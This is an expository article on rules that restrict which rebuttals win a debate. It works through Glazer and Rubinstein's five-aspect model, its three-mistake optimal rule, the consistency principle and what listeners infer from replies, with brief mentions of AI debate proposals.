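# Restricting Rebuttals to Arguments Related to the Opening Claim

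## What it means to restrict a rebuttal

Many debates are decided by a listener who has to choose between the two sides. A restriction on rebuttals is a rule that lets the second speaker win only with a reply that is related in a specified way to what the first speaker said. Economists have studied such rules in mathematical models, American trial courts apply one to cross-examination, and several designs for debates between AI systems include one. These rules can lead the listener to disregard good evidence, which makes them seem odd at first.

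*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) introduced the puzzle with a public debate about education in the world's capital cities. One speaker presents solid evidence that the level of education in Bangkok has fallen. The opponent wants to show that education has risen in most capitals and has equally solid evidence of a rise in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to present only one of the four. Asked which city would make the strongest reply, about half of the students who answered chose Manila.

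Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a sensible listener might want to treat the four cities differently, because she can hear only a small part of the evidence and has to learn as much as possible from it. They allow that the preference for Manila could instead be a fallacy. At face value, the choice of city should make no difference, because each capital counts equally and the distance from Bangkok to Manila has no bearing on what happened in most capitals.

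### Two debaters and a listener short of time

In their model, the listener must choose between two outcomes. The right choice depends on five independent facts, called aspects, each of which favours one outcome or the other. All five have equal weight, so the right outcome is the one that at least three aspects support. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible states. Both debaters know the true state, but the listener does not. Each debater wants to win whatever the state is.

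A debater can only show the listener an aspect that favours his own side, and he cannot lie. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later exposition of the same model, gives two possible reasons for the ban on lying. Debaters may hate to lie or fear getting caught, or an argument may have to come with hard evidence. The first speaker shows one aspect (the opening), and then the second shows one (the rebuttal). A persuasion rule, which both know beforehand, determines which side wins for each pair of opening and rebuttal. A debater who has nothing to show on his turn loses.

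A persuasion rule makes a mistake in a state if the wrong side wins when both debaters play as well as they can, with the first speaker foreseeing the reply. The best rule makes mistakes in the fewest of the 32 states. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that this measure is crude in one respect, because it counts ruling against a side with all five aspects in its favour as no worse than ruling against a side with three.

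The case for restricting rebuttals depends on the listener being short of time. If she could hear three arguments, she could ask one debater to show three aspects in his favour and decide for him if he managed it. She would never make a mistake, and she would not need to hear a reply. Glazer and Rubinstein think the shortage is realistic wherever an argument takes more than a short statement. For example, parties to a court case have to bring witnesses, and scientists may have to explain why a finding supports their hypothesis. The same shortage motivates some related work. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a single speaker and a listener who can check at most one of two aspects. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) examined how few bits of an AI debate a judge has to inspect.

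When time is short, an unrestricted right of reply gives the listener almost no help. Suppose that any rebuttal defeats the opening argument. The second speaker then wins unless all five aspects favour the first, and the listener decides wrongly in 15 of the 32 states. If she ignored the debate and always ruled for the same side, she would be wrong in 16. She learns very little from hearing a rebuttal because the second speaker can nearly always offer one.

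A judge learns more from a debate if she asks for a particular kind of evidence, even when the requirement has nothing to do with the merits. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a politician who wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages went together with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, may submit four historical examples each. Both are sure to have four, so producing them proves nothing. But the politician could announce a preference for examples from countries with seven letters in their names. Although the number of letters is irrelevant, the economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have some that fit. If one example in ten came from such a country, an economist with 32 examples would have about a 97 per cent chance of having at least one that fits, while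 an economist with 8 would have about a 57 per cent chance.

Heckett and Conitzer show that when one side has 32 examples and the other has 8, some rule identifies the better-supplied side with at least 99.99 per cent accuracy. They mark a small random share of all possible sets of four examples, separately for each economist, and let a marked set beat an unmarked one. If both economists submit marked sets, a random draw made in advance for that pair of sets decides. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, while one with 8 can form only 70. With about 0.45 per cent of sets marked, the first has some 160 marked sets on average and the second has fewer than one, so the first can almost always find a set that wins. Nobody could use this rule as it stands, because the table of outcomes would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. The rule also relies on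 each economist knowing what the other could submit.

Heckett and Conitzer's economists submit their examples at the same time, so the politician's demand cannot depend on an opening. When debaters take turns, the listener can base the demand on the opening claim. In the five-aspect model, a listener who always demanded the same aspect in reply, whatever the opening, would be wrong in 10 of the 32 states, and no other fixed list of acceptable replies does better. If the acceptable replies may vary with the opening, the number falls to three, which Glazer and Rubinstein proved is the minimum for debates of this form.

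### Three restrictions that are easy to confuse

So far "a set relation to the opening" has been left vague, and it covers at least three different requirements.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the restriction is that the second speaker must give a listed rebuttal, meaning a reply that the persuasion rule accepts against that particular opening. In their notation, a persuasion rule *F* assigns to each opening λ₁ a set of replies *F*(λ₁), and the second speaker wins exactly when his reply λ₂ belongs to that set. For example, the set for Bangkok might contain Cairo and Brussels but not Manila. Under this definition, the listed replies don't have to resemble the opening.

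A same-subject rebuttal must resemble the opening by falling in the same ordinary category. A listener who accepts only another Far Eastern city against Bangkok applies such a rule, and only Manila passes among the four cities. American federal courts use a version of this rule in trials. Under Rule 611, *Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence*, cross-examination "should not go beyond the subject matter of the direct examination", except to test the witness's credibility.

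A direct refutation shows that a claim made in the opening is false. To refute the claim that education declined in Bangkok, the opponent would have to show that it had not, perhaps because the report mixed up the figures for two years. Good news from Manila would not refute that claim, however close Manila is. This third requirement fits naturally with AI debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a recursive form in which the opponent picks one sub-claim of the first debater's argument and the debate continues on that sub-claim alone.

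People mix these requirements up partly because a single reply can satisfy more than one. A reply about Manila is on the same subject as a claim about Bangkok, and a persuasion rule may also list it. A corrected figure for Bangkok directly refutes the claim and is also on the same subject. Less familiar replies meet one requirement but not another. A rule may list a reply about a distant place that is not on the same subject, and a reply about a nearby city may be on the same subject without refuting the opening claim.

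### Barring a reply and giving it no weight

Any of the three requirements can operate in two ways. The rule may bar the offending reply, so that the listener never hears it, or allow the reply but give it no weight. Glazer and Rubinstein distinguish *procedural rules*, which determine who speaks when and what sort of argument each debater may raise, from the *persuasion rule*, which connects what the debaters said to the outcome. Their own restriction is part of the persuasion rule. The second speaker may answer Bangkok with Mexico City, but he loses if Mexico City is not on the list. Irving and colleagues similarly propose that a debater whose first answer has met a good objection may switch to a new one, but that switching counts as admitting defeat.

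In the five-aspect model, both methods of restricting rebuttals produce the same winner in all 32 states. A second speaker who has a listed rebuttal will use it under either method. If he has none, he loses either by giving an unlisted reply or, when the procedure bars unlisted replies, by having nothing to say.

A courtroom judge who sustains an objection before the witness answers keeps the answer from the jury, but jurors who are told to ignore an answer they have already heard may be unable to do so. An unlisted reply still gives the listener evidence. When she hears about Mexico City, she learns that education rose there, and she may also suspect that the speaker had nothing better to offer. If nothing binds her to the rule, she may be tempted to act on what she has heard. The model sets this temptation aside at first by treating the listener as someone who simply follows the persuasion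 rule.

### What the theorem does not prove

The three-mistake result, the best-known theorem on restricted rebuttals, supports the first restriction, the listed rebuttal. In the model, the second speaker *cannot* reply on the opener's dimension, because the first speaker has already shown that this aspect favours him and nobody can lie. The result is therefore misdescribed when people paraphrase it, as they often do, as "reply on the dimension the opener raised". Glazer and Rubinstein remark, about a version in which both debaters speak at once, that specifying who wins when both argue from the same aspect is redundant. It is also redundant when they take turns, because the two never argue from the same aspect.

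Taken literally, the paraphrase describes a bad rule. The second speaker could never give an acceptable reply, so the first speaker would win whenever he had even one aspect to show. The listener would be wrong in 15 states, as many as if she accepted every reply.

"Dimension" could be read more charitably as "general subject", which turns the paraphrase into a same-subject rule. The second speaker can at least comply with that rule, but it differs from the one in the theorem and performs worse. Requiring a Far Eastern city in answer to a Far Eastern city, and a city from elsewhere in answer to a city from elsewhere, produces seven mistakes. Rubinstein's popular account may have encouraged the confusion. In *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, a chapter of his book *Economic Fables*, he writes that the reply to Bangkok should be "proximate" to the opening, and that most people understand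 this geographically. This seems right as a description of what people find convincing in the Bangkok story, but the theorem is about which list of replies leads to the fewest mistakes, and it does not involve geographic distance.

Direct refutation differs even more, because it is possible only if the opener can say something false. Glazer and Rubinstein briefly describe a debate in which he can. The first speaker names three aspects that he says favour him, without proving any of them, and the second speaker wins if and only if he can prove that one of the three actually favours his own side. If the first speaker has three aspects on his side, he names those and wins. If he has two or fewer, at least one of his three claims must be false, and the second speaker can prove it. The listener never has to check proof of more than one aspect, and she makes no mistakes.

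This debate results in fewer mistakes than the theorem's minimum of three, and it requires less evidence. The theorem does not cover it because the theorem assumes that debaters can only show aspects in their own favour, whereas here a debater can make an unproved claim about three aspects. Glazer and Rubinstein kept the assumption because they wanted to study the relationship between arguments and counterarguments.

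## The rule with the fewest mistakes in a five-aspect debate

Three mistakes is the minimum only if each debater gets just one argument, which must prove an aspect in his own favour, and each of the five aspects independently favours the first speaker with probability one half. These probabilities make all 32 states equally likely, so three mistakes mean a wrong ruling about 9 per cent of the time.

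Glazer and Rubinstein use five aspects because three would make the problem too easy. The listener could ask one speaker to show two aspects, which is a majority of three, and she would never be wrong. Two arguments alone cannot establish a majority of five.

Each state's name lists the aspects that favour the first speaker, or opener. In state {1, 2}, aspects 1 and 2 favour the opener and the other three favour the second speaker, so the second speaker should win.

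### The table and its three mistakes

Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rule has the following listed rebuttals. The last column follows from the other two.

| Opening | Listed rebuttals | Aspects the opener must hold to win with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4, 5 |

Suppose the opener shows aspect 2. The second speaker wins if he can show aspect 3 or aspect 5, and he can show either one unless the opener holds it, so this opening wins only if the opener holds 2, 3 and 5. Showing aspect 2 proves only that the opener holds 2, but the second speaker's failure to show a listed rebuttal establishes that the opener also holds 3 and 5. In general, an opening wins exactly when the opener holds that aspect and every listed rebuttal to it. Since the opener knows the state, he wins the debate whenever he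 holds all the aspects in at least one row of the last column.

In state {2, 3, 5}, the opener has a majority and should win. If he opens with 3, the second speaker wins by showing 4. If he opens with 5, the second speaker wins by showing either 1 or 4. If he opens with 2, the second speaker needs 3 or 5 to win but has only 1 and 4. The opener foresees this, so he opens with 2 and wins.

In state {1, 4} the opener should lose, and he does, because the second speaker holds aspect 2 and can use it to rebut either of the opener's possible openings.

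The rule goes wrong in three states:

- In {1, 2}, the opener shows 1. Only 2 would rebut it, and he holds that too, so he wins with two aspects against three.
- In {3, 4}, he shows 3 and wins in the same way.
- In {1, 3, 5}, he has a majority but no good opening. The second speaker answers 1 with 2, and answers either 3 or 5 with 4.

We can check that there are no others by sorting the states by the number of aspects the opener holds. With no aspects or one, he always loses, because every opening has at least one listed rebuttal. With two, he wins only in {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Of the ten states with three aspects, he loses only {1, 3, 5}. With four or five, he always wins.

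The numbers are arbitrary labels. If the listener shuffled them before announcing the table, the new rule would make three mistakes as well.

### Why no rule of this kind does better

Glazer and Rubinstein use the last column of the table to prove the minimum number of mistakes. Any persuasion rule for this kind of debate produces a column like this, with one set of aspects for each of the five openings. The listener wants the opener to win in all ten states where he holds exactly three aspects, and to lose whenever he holds fewer.

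A row that requires three aspects lets the opener win one of those ten states, the one in which he holds exactly those three. A row that requires only two lets him win three of the ten, since the third aspect may be any of the remaining three, but it also lets him win when he holds only that pair, which is a mistake. A row that requires only one aspect produces five mistakes, because the opener wins with that aspect alone and with that aspect plus any one of the other four. Rows that require four or five aspects don't let him win any of the ten states.

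The difficulty is that there are ten bare majorities and only five rows. With rows of three aspects, the listener can get just five of the ten right. Rows of two aspects cover more of them, at the price of one mistake each:

| Different pairs required | Wrong rulings for the opener | Fewest wrong rulings against him | Fewest mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One | 1 | 3 | 4 |
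| Two | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With one pair, the opener wins at most 3 + 4 = 7 of the ten states, which leaves at least three wrong rulings against him and one in his favour. With two pairs, he wins at most 6 + 3 = 9. Four or more pairs would produce at least four mistakes. If two rows required the same pair, one of the rows would be wasted. Every rule therefore makes at least three mistakes.

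The table above corresponds to two pairs. The listener can also reach the minimum number of mistakes with three pairs. Under one such rule, only 2 rebuts 1, 3 or 5 rebuts 2, 1 or 5 rebuts 3, only 3 rebuts 4, and only 4 rebuts 5. The opener then wins every state he should win, but he also wins {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}, which he should lose. This rule also makes three mistakes, but all of them favour the opener.

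### One speaker, or both at once

The listener could instead let one debater give both arguments, or have each debater choose one without hearing the other's.

If only one debater speaks and the listener accepts any two arguments, the speaker wins whenever at least two aspects favor him. The listener is then wrong in the ten states in which exactly two do. She can cut these mistakes to four by dividing the aspects into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requiring both arguments to come from the same group. If three or more aspects favor the speaker, at least two of them must be in the same group, so he never loses when he should win. He wins wrongly only when the aspects that favor him are exactly {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}.

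Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a rule for one speaker must make at least four mistakes and that, apart from relabelling, only this rule makes exactly four. The minimum follows from the count used above. Each accepted pair produces one mistake, so a rule with fewer than four mistakes could accept at most three pairs. Any three pairs drawn from five aspects include two that share an aspect, so together they cover at most eight of the ten bare majorities. The rule then wrongly decides against the speaker in at least two cases, which brings the total to at least five mistakes. Accepting fewer pairs produces even more mistakes.

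A lone speaker who gives two arguments can establish only two aspects. In a debate with a rebuttal, the opener can establish three, because the second speaker has every reason to produce a listed rebuttal if he has one. This improves accuracy by only one state in 32.

When both debaters speak at once, the minimum number of mistakes rises to five. Under a rule that achieves this minimum, the aspects are arranged in a circle, and the second debater wins if and only if he names a neighbour of the aspect that the first debater names. In state {1, 2}, the second debater can beat 1 with 5 and 2 with 3, but he has to guess which one the first debater will name. Each side wins half the time, so the state counts as half a mistake. The same happens in nine other states, which brings the total to five mistakes.

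Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, suggests that taking turns makes it easier for the debater who is in the right to corner his opponent. The optimal table is consistent with this. If the listener kept the table but both debaters chose their arguments at the same time, the number of mistakes would rise from three to five. In {1, 3}, for instance, the second speaker should win. He has a listed rebuttal to each opening (2 against 1, and 4 against 3), but no single reply works against both, so he wins only half the time if he can't hear the opening first. This happens in five states. The change helps the listener only in {1, 3, 5}, where the opener should win and now does so half the time.

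Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a mixed procedure, in which Debater 1 gives the first argument and his choice of argument determines which debater gives the second. The minimum number of mistakes is again three.

### What the link between opening and rebuttal adds

Restricting rebuttals makes some replies worthless, and which replies are worthless can depend on the opening. The following calculation separates these two effects. A reader can repeat it using only a list of the 32 states.

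A listener who guesses blindly makes 16 mistakes, one who accepts every rebuttal makes 15, and one who uses the best fixed list of rebuttals makes 10. Now suppose the listener also fixes in advance a list of openings she will accept, and the same rebuttals count against every accepted opening. The opener wins if he holds at least one accepted opening and every accepted rebuttal.

The best lists of this kind produce eight mistakes. For example, the listener might accept only 1 or 3 as an opening and only 2 as a rebuttal. The opener then wins if he holds 2 and at least one of 1 and 3. He wins wrongly in {1, 2} and {2, 3}. He loses wrongly in {2, 4, 5} and in the five states where he has a majority without aspect 2.

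Other pairs of fixed lists do no better:

- If the listener accepts no rebuttals, she makes at least ten mistakes.
- If she accepts one, the opener always loses the five states in which he has a majority without that aspect. Whichever openings she accepts, she makes at least three more mistakes.
- If she accepts two, the opener holds both of them in only seven of the 16 states he should win, which means at least nine mistakes.
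- If she accepts three or more, she makes at least twelve.

Fixed lists lead to eight mistakes, eight fewer than a blind guess. Letting the accepted rebuttals depend on the opening reduces the number to three. Under fixed lists, every successful opener has to hold the same aspects, so in the example an opener without aspect 2 can never win, even if he holds the other four. Under the optimal table, he can win by opening with 3 if he also holds 4, or with 5 if he also holds 1 and 4.

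Even when one speaker gave both arguments, the listener cut her mistakes from ten to four by making the second argument she would accept depend on the first. In this model, connecting the two arguments reduces mistakes more than having a second person give one of them.

### The debate consistency principle

Under the optimal table, the opener wins if they show 1 and the second speaker replies with 3, but also if they show 3 and the second speaker replies with 1. This looks like a defect because both debates present the same two facts, one for each side, and whichever comes first prevails.

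Glazer and Rubinstein's *debate consistency principle* is that this should never happen. In the 2001 paper, it requires that for any two aspects, at least one must be a good rebuttal to the other. In the later exposition, Glazer and Rubinstein give a stricter version, under which exactly one of the two must rebut the other. Blanchenay points out that the optimal table violates the stricter version in a second way, because 4 and 5 rebut each other.

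Every optimal rule breaks even the weaker version of the principle because it lists too few rebuttals. Five aspects form ten pairs, and the principle requires a listed rebuttal within each pair, so a consistent rule must list at least ten. The optimal table lists 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8. Every other optimal rule with two rows of two aspects also lists eight, because each of its remaining rows must have exactly three aspects. An optimal rule with three rows of two aspects lists seven. In the optimal table, the pairs without a listed rebuttal are 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 3 and 5.

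A listener can keep the principle if she is willing to make more mistakes. Suppose she arranges the aspects in a circle and accepts, against each opening, either of the next two aspects. Each pair then has exactly one aspect that rebuts the other, so the rule satisfies even the stricter version. The opener wins if and only if he holds three aspects in a row on the circle. He never wins wrongly, but he wrongly loses in the five states where he holds exactly three aspects and they are not all in a row. Going through the cases by the number of two-aspect rows, as in the proof above, shows that every consistent rule makes at least five mistakes. A listener who insisted on consistency would do better to hear only one speaker, which leads to four mistakes.

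Good design therefore includes some violations of the principle, at least in this model. The listener wants to know who holds the other aspects, and an opening of 1 followed by a reply of 3 gives her different information about that from an opening of 3 followed by a reply of 1. The principle seems compelling if a debate is a contest of strength between two arguments, since order should not matter in such a contest, but here all aspects are equally strong. This does not settle what she can infer from each reply, or whether she would still want to follow the rule after hearing it.

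### Changing the assumptions

The five-aspect model is small enough that one can change its assumptions one by one and count again.

Equal weights are a hard case for the listener. If aspect 1 instead counts three times as much as each of the others, a side needs four points out of seven. The opener should then win if he holds aspect 1 and any other aspect, or if he holds 2, 3, 4 and 5. That makes five minimal winning sets, the same as the number of openings. The listener can avoid all mistakes by letting only 2 rebut an opening of 1, only 1 rebut an opening of 3, 4 or 5, and any of 3, 4 and 5 rebut an opening of 2. Smaller differences in weight may not help. If any three aspects still outweigh the other two, the right side wins in the same states as under equal weights, and the minimum remains three mistakes.

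Independence between the aspects also makes the listener's task harder. All three mistakes of the optimal table occur in states where the aspects split three to two, and such splits become rarer if the aspects tend to agree. Suppose that a hidden coin toss determines whether each aspect favours the opener with probability 0.8 or with probability 0.2. The chance of a wrong ruling then falls from about 9 per cent to just under 4 per cent. If the listener knows that two of the five aspects always point the same way, she can avoid all three mistakes by labelling those aspects 2 and 3, because the opener holds exactly one of aspects 2 and 3 in each mistaken state.

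**Fully informed debaters.** The model is much more sensitive to what the debaters know. In each of the nine states where the opener holds exactly three aspects and wins, only one of his three openings succeeds. For example, in {2, 3, 5} he has to open with 2, and he can work this out only if he knows who holds every aspect. If he instead picks at random among the aspects he holds, while the second speaker still replies as well as he can, the expected number of mistakes rises from three to ten, which is no better than a rule that considers only one named aspect.

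Gaps in the second speaker's evidence can be just as damaging. In {1, 4} he holds three aspects, but if the opener shows 1, he has to answer with 2. If he can't prove 2, he loses, even if he can prove 3 and 5. Allowing only a few rebuttals to each opening claim makes the rule accurate when debaters are well prepared, but prone to error when they aren't.

Heckett and Conitzer study how incomplete knowledge affects the error rate in a more general setting, where both sides choose at the same time and the better-supported side has more possible submissions. When each debater knows what the other could submit, the lowest achievable error falls faster than any power of the ratio between the two numbers of submissions. When each knows only his own possible submissions, Heckett and Conitzer use a simpler rule, in which the listener ranks all possible submissions at random, announces the ranking,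 and rules for the side whose submission ranks higher. Each debater submits his highest-ranked option, so he doesn't need to know anything about his opponent.

For the two economists with 32 and 8 historical examples, this gives the wrong winner about 0.19 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.0035 per cent for the rule with marked sets, which relies on shared knowledge. Both figures are low because one side has so many more submissions than the other. But Heckett and Conitzer also construct debates with private knowledge in which no rule can reduce the error below half the ratio of the weaker side's submissions to the stronger side's, because neither side knows the other's evidence.

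Glazer and Rubinstein show that all the remaining mistakes come from the ban on raising aspects that favour the other side. If the opener may concede an aspect as well as claim one, he has ten possible moves, one for each bare majority. When he claims an aspect, the listener uses the circular rule from the discussion of consistency. When he concedes one, the second speaker must show the aspect just before it on the circle or one of the two just after it. For example, if aspects 2, 3 and 5 favour the opener, he can concede aspect 1. His opponent then needs 5, 2 or 3, and has none of them. An opener with a majority can always win by a claim or a concession, and an opener without one never can, so the listener makes no mistakes.

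The listener in the model always picks a winner without using chance. Heckett and Conitzer show that tossing a coin after some pairs of arguments can reduce mistakes when both sides speak at once. In one of their examples, a rule with coin tosses is wrong 5 per cent of the time, while rules without them are wrong at least 5.6 per cent of the time.

Randomizing the ruling cannot reduce the expected number of mistakes when the debaters take turns and both know the state. Suppose the listener assigns the opener some chance of winning after each pair of arguments. She could produce the same chances by drawing a cut-off between 0 and 1 at random and ruling for him whenever his assigned chance exceeds it. Each cut-off gives an ordinary rule with at least three mistakes, and the opener's best move under the original chances is also a best move under every cut-off. The expected number of mistakes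 under the randomized rule is therefore the average over all cut-offs, which is at least three.

Although the optimal table is chosen by counting all mistakes equally, whatever their size, it never rules against a side that holds four or five aspects. A listener who accepts every rebuttal, however, rules against the opener in all five states where the opener holds four.

The direction of the mistakes matters more. Chevaleyre and Maudet, in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, distinguish between ruling for a speaker who lacks a majority and ruling against one who has it. They note that every mistake is one or the other depending on whose side one looks from, but that the distinction shows which side a rule favours. If the listener regards a wrong ruling for the opener as *c* times as bad as a wrong ruling against him, the four kinds of rule in the proof cost 5, *c* + 3, 2*c* + 1 and 3*c*:

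- When *c* is less than 1, she should choose the rule whose three mistakes all favour the opener.
- When *c* is between 1 and 2, the original table is best.
- When *c* is more than 2, the circular rule is best, although it makes five mistakes, because all five go against the opener.

A listener who puts the burden of proof on the opener might well choose the circular rule, which is also the one that satisfies the consistency principle.

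### More than five aspects

With more aspects, two arguments cover a smaller part of the evidence. Seven aspects have 35 bare majorities and only seven possible openings, and eleven aspects have 462 bare majorities and eleven openings. An opening with a long list of rebuttals can still establish several aspects, but the number of majorities grows much faster than the number of openings that could distinguish them.

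Chevaleyre and Maudet began to explore this growth for a single speaker and left debates with a rebuttal for later work. They analysed two simple rules. The first lets the speaker show any *k* aspects. He never loses wrongly as long as *k* is no more than a majority, but he wins wrongly whenever he has at least *k* aspects and still lacks a majority. With 21 aspects and three arguments, he wins wrongly in practically every state he should lose. The second rule requires him to show one particular set of aspects. A set of several aspects is no better than a single named aspect, which gives the wrong answer about 41 per cent of the time when there are 21 aspects.

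Finding the best rule also becomes harder as debates grow. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a computer can check a given rule's error quickly, in time that grows polynomially with the length of the debate's full description. But deciding whether any rule avoids all mistakes is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems with no known fast general method. These results concern their general framework, in which a description lists every possible state and argument. Each additional aspect doubles the number of states, so this list becomes enormous when there are many aspects.

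## What a listener infers when the reply is about something else

Under the optimal table, a second speaker who answers aspect 1 with aspect 3 loses, although he has proved as much as the opener. A listener who only counted the aspects shown would have one for each side and three unknown, so she would think the sides equally likely to be right. She would think the same if he had replied with 2. But only 2 wins against 1, so he would have shown 2 if it favoured him. By showing 3, he unwillingly reveals that aspect 2 favours the opener.

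### What each reply gives away

To turn that admission into a probability, the listener must know how both debaters behave in every state, so Glazer and Rubinstein specify their strategies. The opener shows the lowest-numbered aspect that his opponent has no listed rebuttal to. If there is none, he will lose anyway, and he shows the lowest-numbered aspect he holds. The second speaker gives the lowest-numbered listed rebuttal he can. If he has none, he also shows the lowest-numbered aspect he holds.

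An opener who follows this strategy shows aspect 1 in 13 of the 32 states. In one of those states, every aspect favors him, so the second speaker has no reply. The other 12 divide as follows.

| Reply to 1 | What the opener may hold | Probability that the opener is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} or {1, 3, 5} | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 3 | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} or {1, 2, 4, 5} | 3/4 = 0.75 |
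| 4 | {1, 2, 3} or {1, 2, 3, 5} | 1 |
| 5 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 |

After a reply of 3, the listener knows that aspects 1 and 2 favour the opener, who needs one more for a majority. He has it unless 4 and 5 both favour his opponent, which happens in one of the four remaining states. After a reply of 4, the listener knows that the opener has 3 as well, because the second speaker skipped both 2 and 3. The opener then has three aspects and must be right.

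The figure of 0.2 comes from what the listener infers from the opener's choice, since a second speaker who replies with 2 hasn't skipped anything. Taken literally, the exchange leaves eight possible states, and the opener has a majority in four of them. But an opener who held both 3 and 4 would have opened with 3 and won, and one who held 1, 4 and 5 would have opened with 5 and won. This rules out three of the four majority states, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4, 5}. The opener has a majority in only one of the five remaining states, {1, 3, 5}.

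For each of these replies, the side that wins under the table is also the side more likely to be right. The same is true of the ten exchanges that follow the other four openings. In nine of the ten, the listener ends up certain who is right. The exception is an opening of 3 answered by 1, after which the opener is right in two of the three possible states. The table picks the wrong winner in three states, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. These are the states in the three uncertain exchanges where the side less likely to be right is in fact right.

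So the listener does not need to commit to the rule in advance. If she expects the debaters to behave this way, she will want to follow the rule after hearing them, and if they expect her to follow it, neither can gain by behaving differently. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies and beliefs a *sequential equilibrium*. Six of the twenty possible exchanges should never happen, but the definition requires the listener to have some belief after those too. When 5 answers 3, for example, she can draw two contradictory inferences. The opener's failure to open with 1 implies that his opponent holds 1 or 2, while the opponent's failure to show either implies that the opponent holds neither. Glazer and Rubinstein have the listener accept the second inference and rule for the opener.

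The second speaker's admission about aspect 2 is more reliable than his further admission about aspect 3 when he replies with 4. The first follows from his wish to win. The second depends only on his habit of showing his lowest-numbered aspect when he has no winning reply, and he would lose nothing by dropping that habit. If he picked at random instead, the opener would be right with probability 6/7 after any of the three unlisted replies, so the listener would still rule for the opener.

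Treating a reply of 3 as an admission about aspect 2 also assumes that a second speaker who holds 2 can prove it. Suppose he can't one time in five, and everyone otherwise behaves as before. Some replies of 3 now come from second speakers who do hold 2, in the states {1}, {1, 4} and {1, 5}, where the opener is wrong. The probability that the opener is right falls from 0.75 to about 0.65. The ruling would be more likely wrong than right only if second speakers lacked the proof more than two-thirds of the time.

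### The same exchange under another convention

All of this depends on what the debaters and the listener expect of one another, and the same game has other sequential equilibria. Glazer and Rubinstein describe one that they find particularly natural. The opener shows the first aspect that favours him, counting up from 1. The second speaker shows the next aspect after it that favours him or, if no later aspect does, the first one that favours him. The listener treats every skipped aspect as conceded. If the opener shows 2 and the second speaker replies with 4, she credits the second speaker with 1 and 4 and the opener with 2 and 3. She then rules for whichever side has more aspects, and for the opener if they are tied.

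The listener makes seven mistakes in this equilibrium. An opener who holds aspect 1 always wins, because even the best reply, aspect 2, only ties the count. He therefore wins wrongly in the five states where he holds 1 alone or with one other aspect. He also wins wrongly with {2, 3}, where the count is tied at two each. He loses wrongly with {2, 4, 5}, because he shows 2, his opponent replies with 3, and the listener credits the opponent with two aspects against one.

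How the listener decides when the counts are tied matters a little. Rubinstein (2000), in *Economics and Language*, gives ties to the second speaker and arrives at six mistakes. The total of six holds only if an opener who has every aspect except 2 departs from the simple order and opens with 3, because opening with 1 would lose under this tie rule.

The same exchange can mean opposite things in the two equilibria. Suppose the opener shows 4 and the second speaker replies with 1. Under the optimal table, this happens only when the opener holds 2, 4 and 5, so he is certainly right, whereas under the natural convention it happens only when he holds 4 and 5, so he is certainly wrong. A listener can't tell which is true from the two aspects alone. She has to know which convention the debaters are following, and a debater who misjudges her convention can lose a debate he ought to win.

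Neither convention corrects itself. Once everyone expects the natural one, nobody gains by being the only person to switch to the table, even though the table leads to fewer than half as many mistakes, so somebody has to announce the table for people to adopt it.

### An ordered list for a single speaker

The idea that citing a later item concedes the earlier ones is older than the five-aspect model. Glazer and Rubinstein trace it to Fishman and Hagerty's *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (1990). That paper asks how much freedom an informed party should have in choosing what to reveal, and finds that limiting this freedom can make disclosures more informative.

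In Glazer and Rubinstein's retelling, the truth is either High or Low, with equal probability. A speaker sees several signals, each of which matches the truth with the same probability *p*, greater than one half. He wants the listener to believe the truth is High, but he can show her only one signal and can't fake it. The best rule puts the signals in a fixed order. If he shows the third signal, the listener assumes that the first two were Low. He therefore does best to show the earliest High signal he has, which makes her assumption correct.

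With *p* = 0.8, if the speaker shows the first signal, the listener believes High with probability 0.8. If the speaker shows the second instead, the probability is 0.5, because one High signal and one conceded Low signal cancel out. It falls to 0.2 for the third and about 0.06 for the fourth, although the speaker shows a genuine High signal each time and all the signals are equally reliable.

Ordering the signals helps the listener considerably. Suppose the speaker has five signals. If the listener draws no inference from which one the speaker picks, a High signal moves her belief only to about 0.6, because the speaker can nearly always find one. On average, she then gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.40. This average falls to 0.32 if she insists on seeing the first signal and ignores the rest, and to 0.27 under the ordered rule. The natural equilibrium of the debate game uses this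 kind of ordering twice, once for the opener and once for the second speaker.

### Implied meaning between opponents

Something similar happens in ordinary conversation, where people regularly convey more than their sentences literally mean. The philosopher Paul Grice developed the standard account of this in the 1960s. If someone asks where a friend lives and is told "somewhere in New York", they normally conclude that the speaker doesn't know the address. Grice explained such conclusions with a *cooperative principle*, which says that speakers contribute what the conversation requires. Its maxims include being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. The listener assumes that the speaker is following these maxims and works out what the speaker must think for the remark to make sense. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way a *conversational implicature*.

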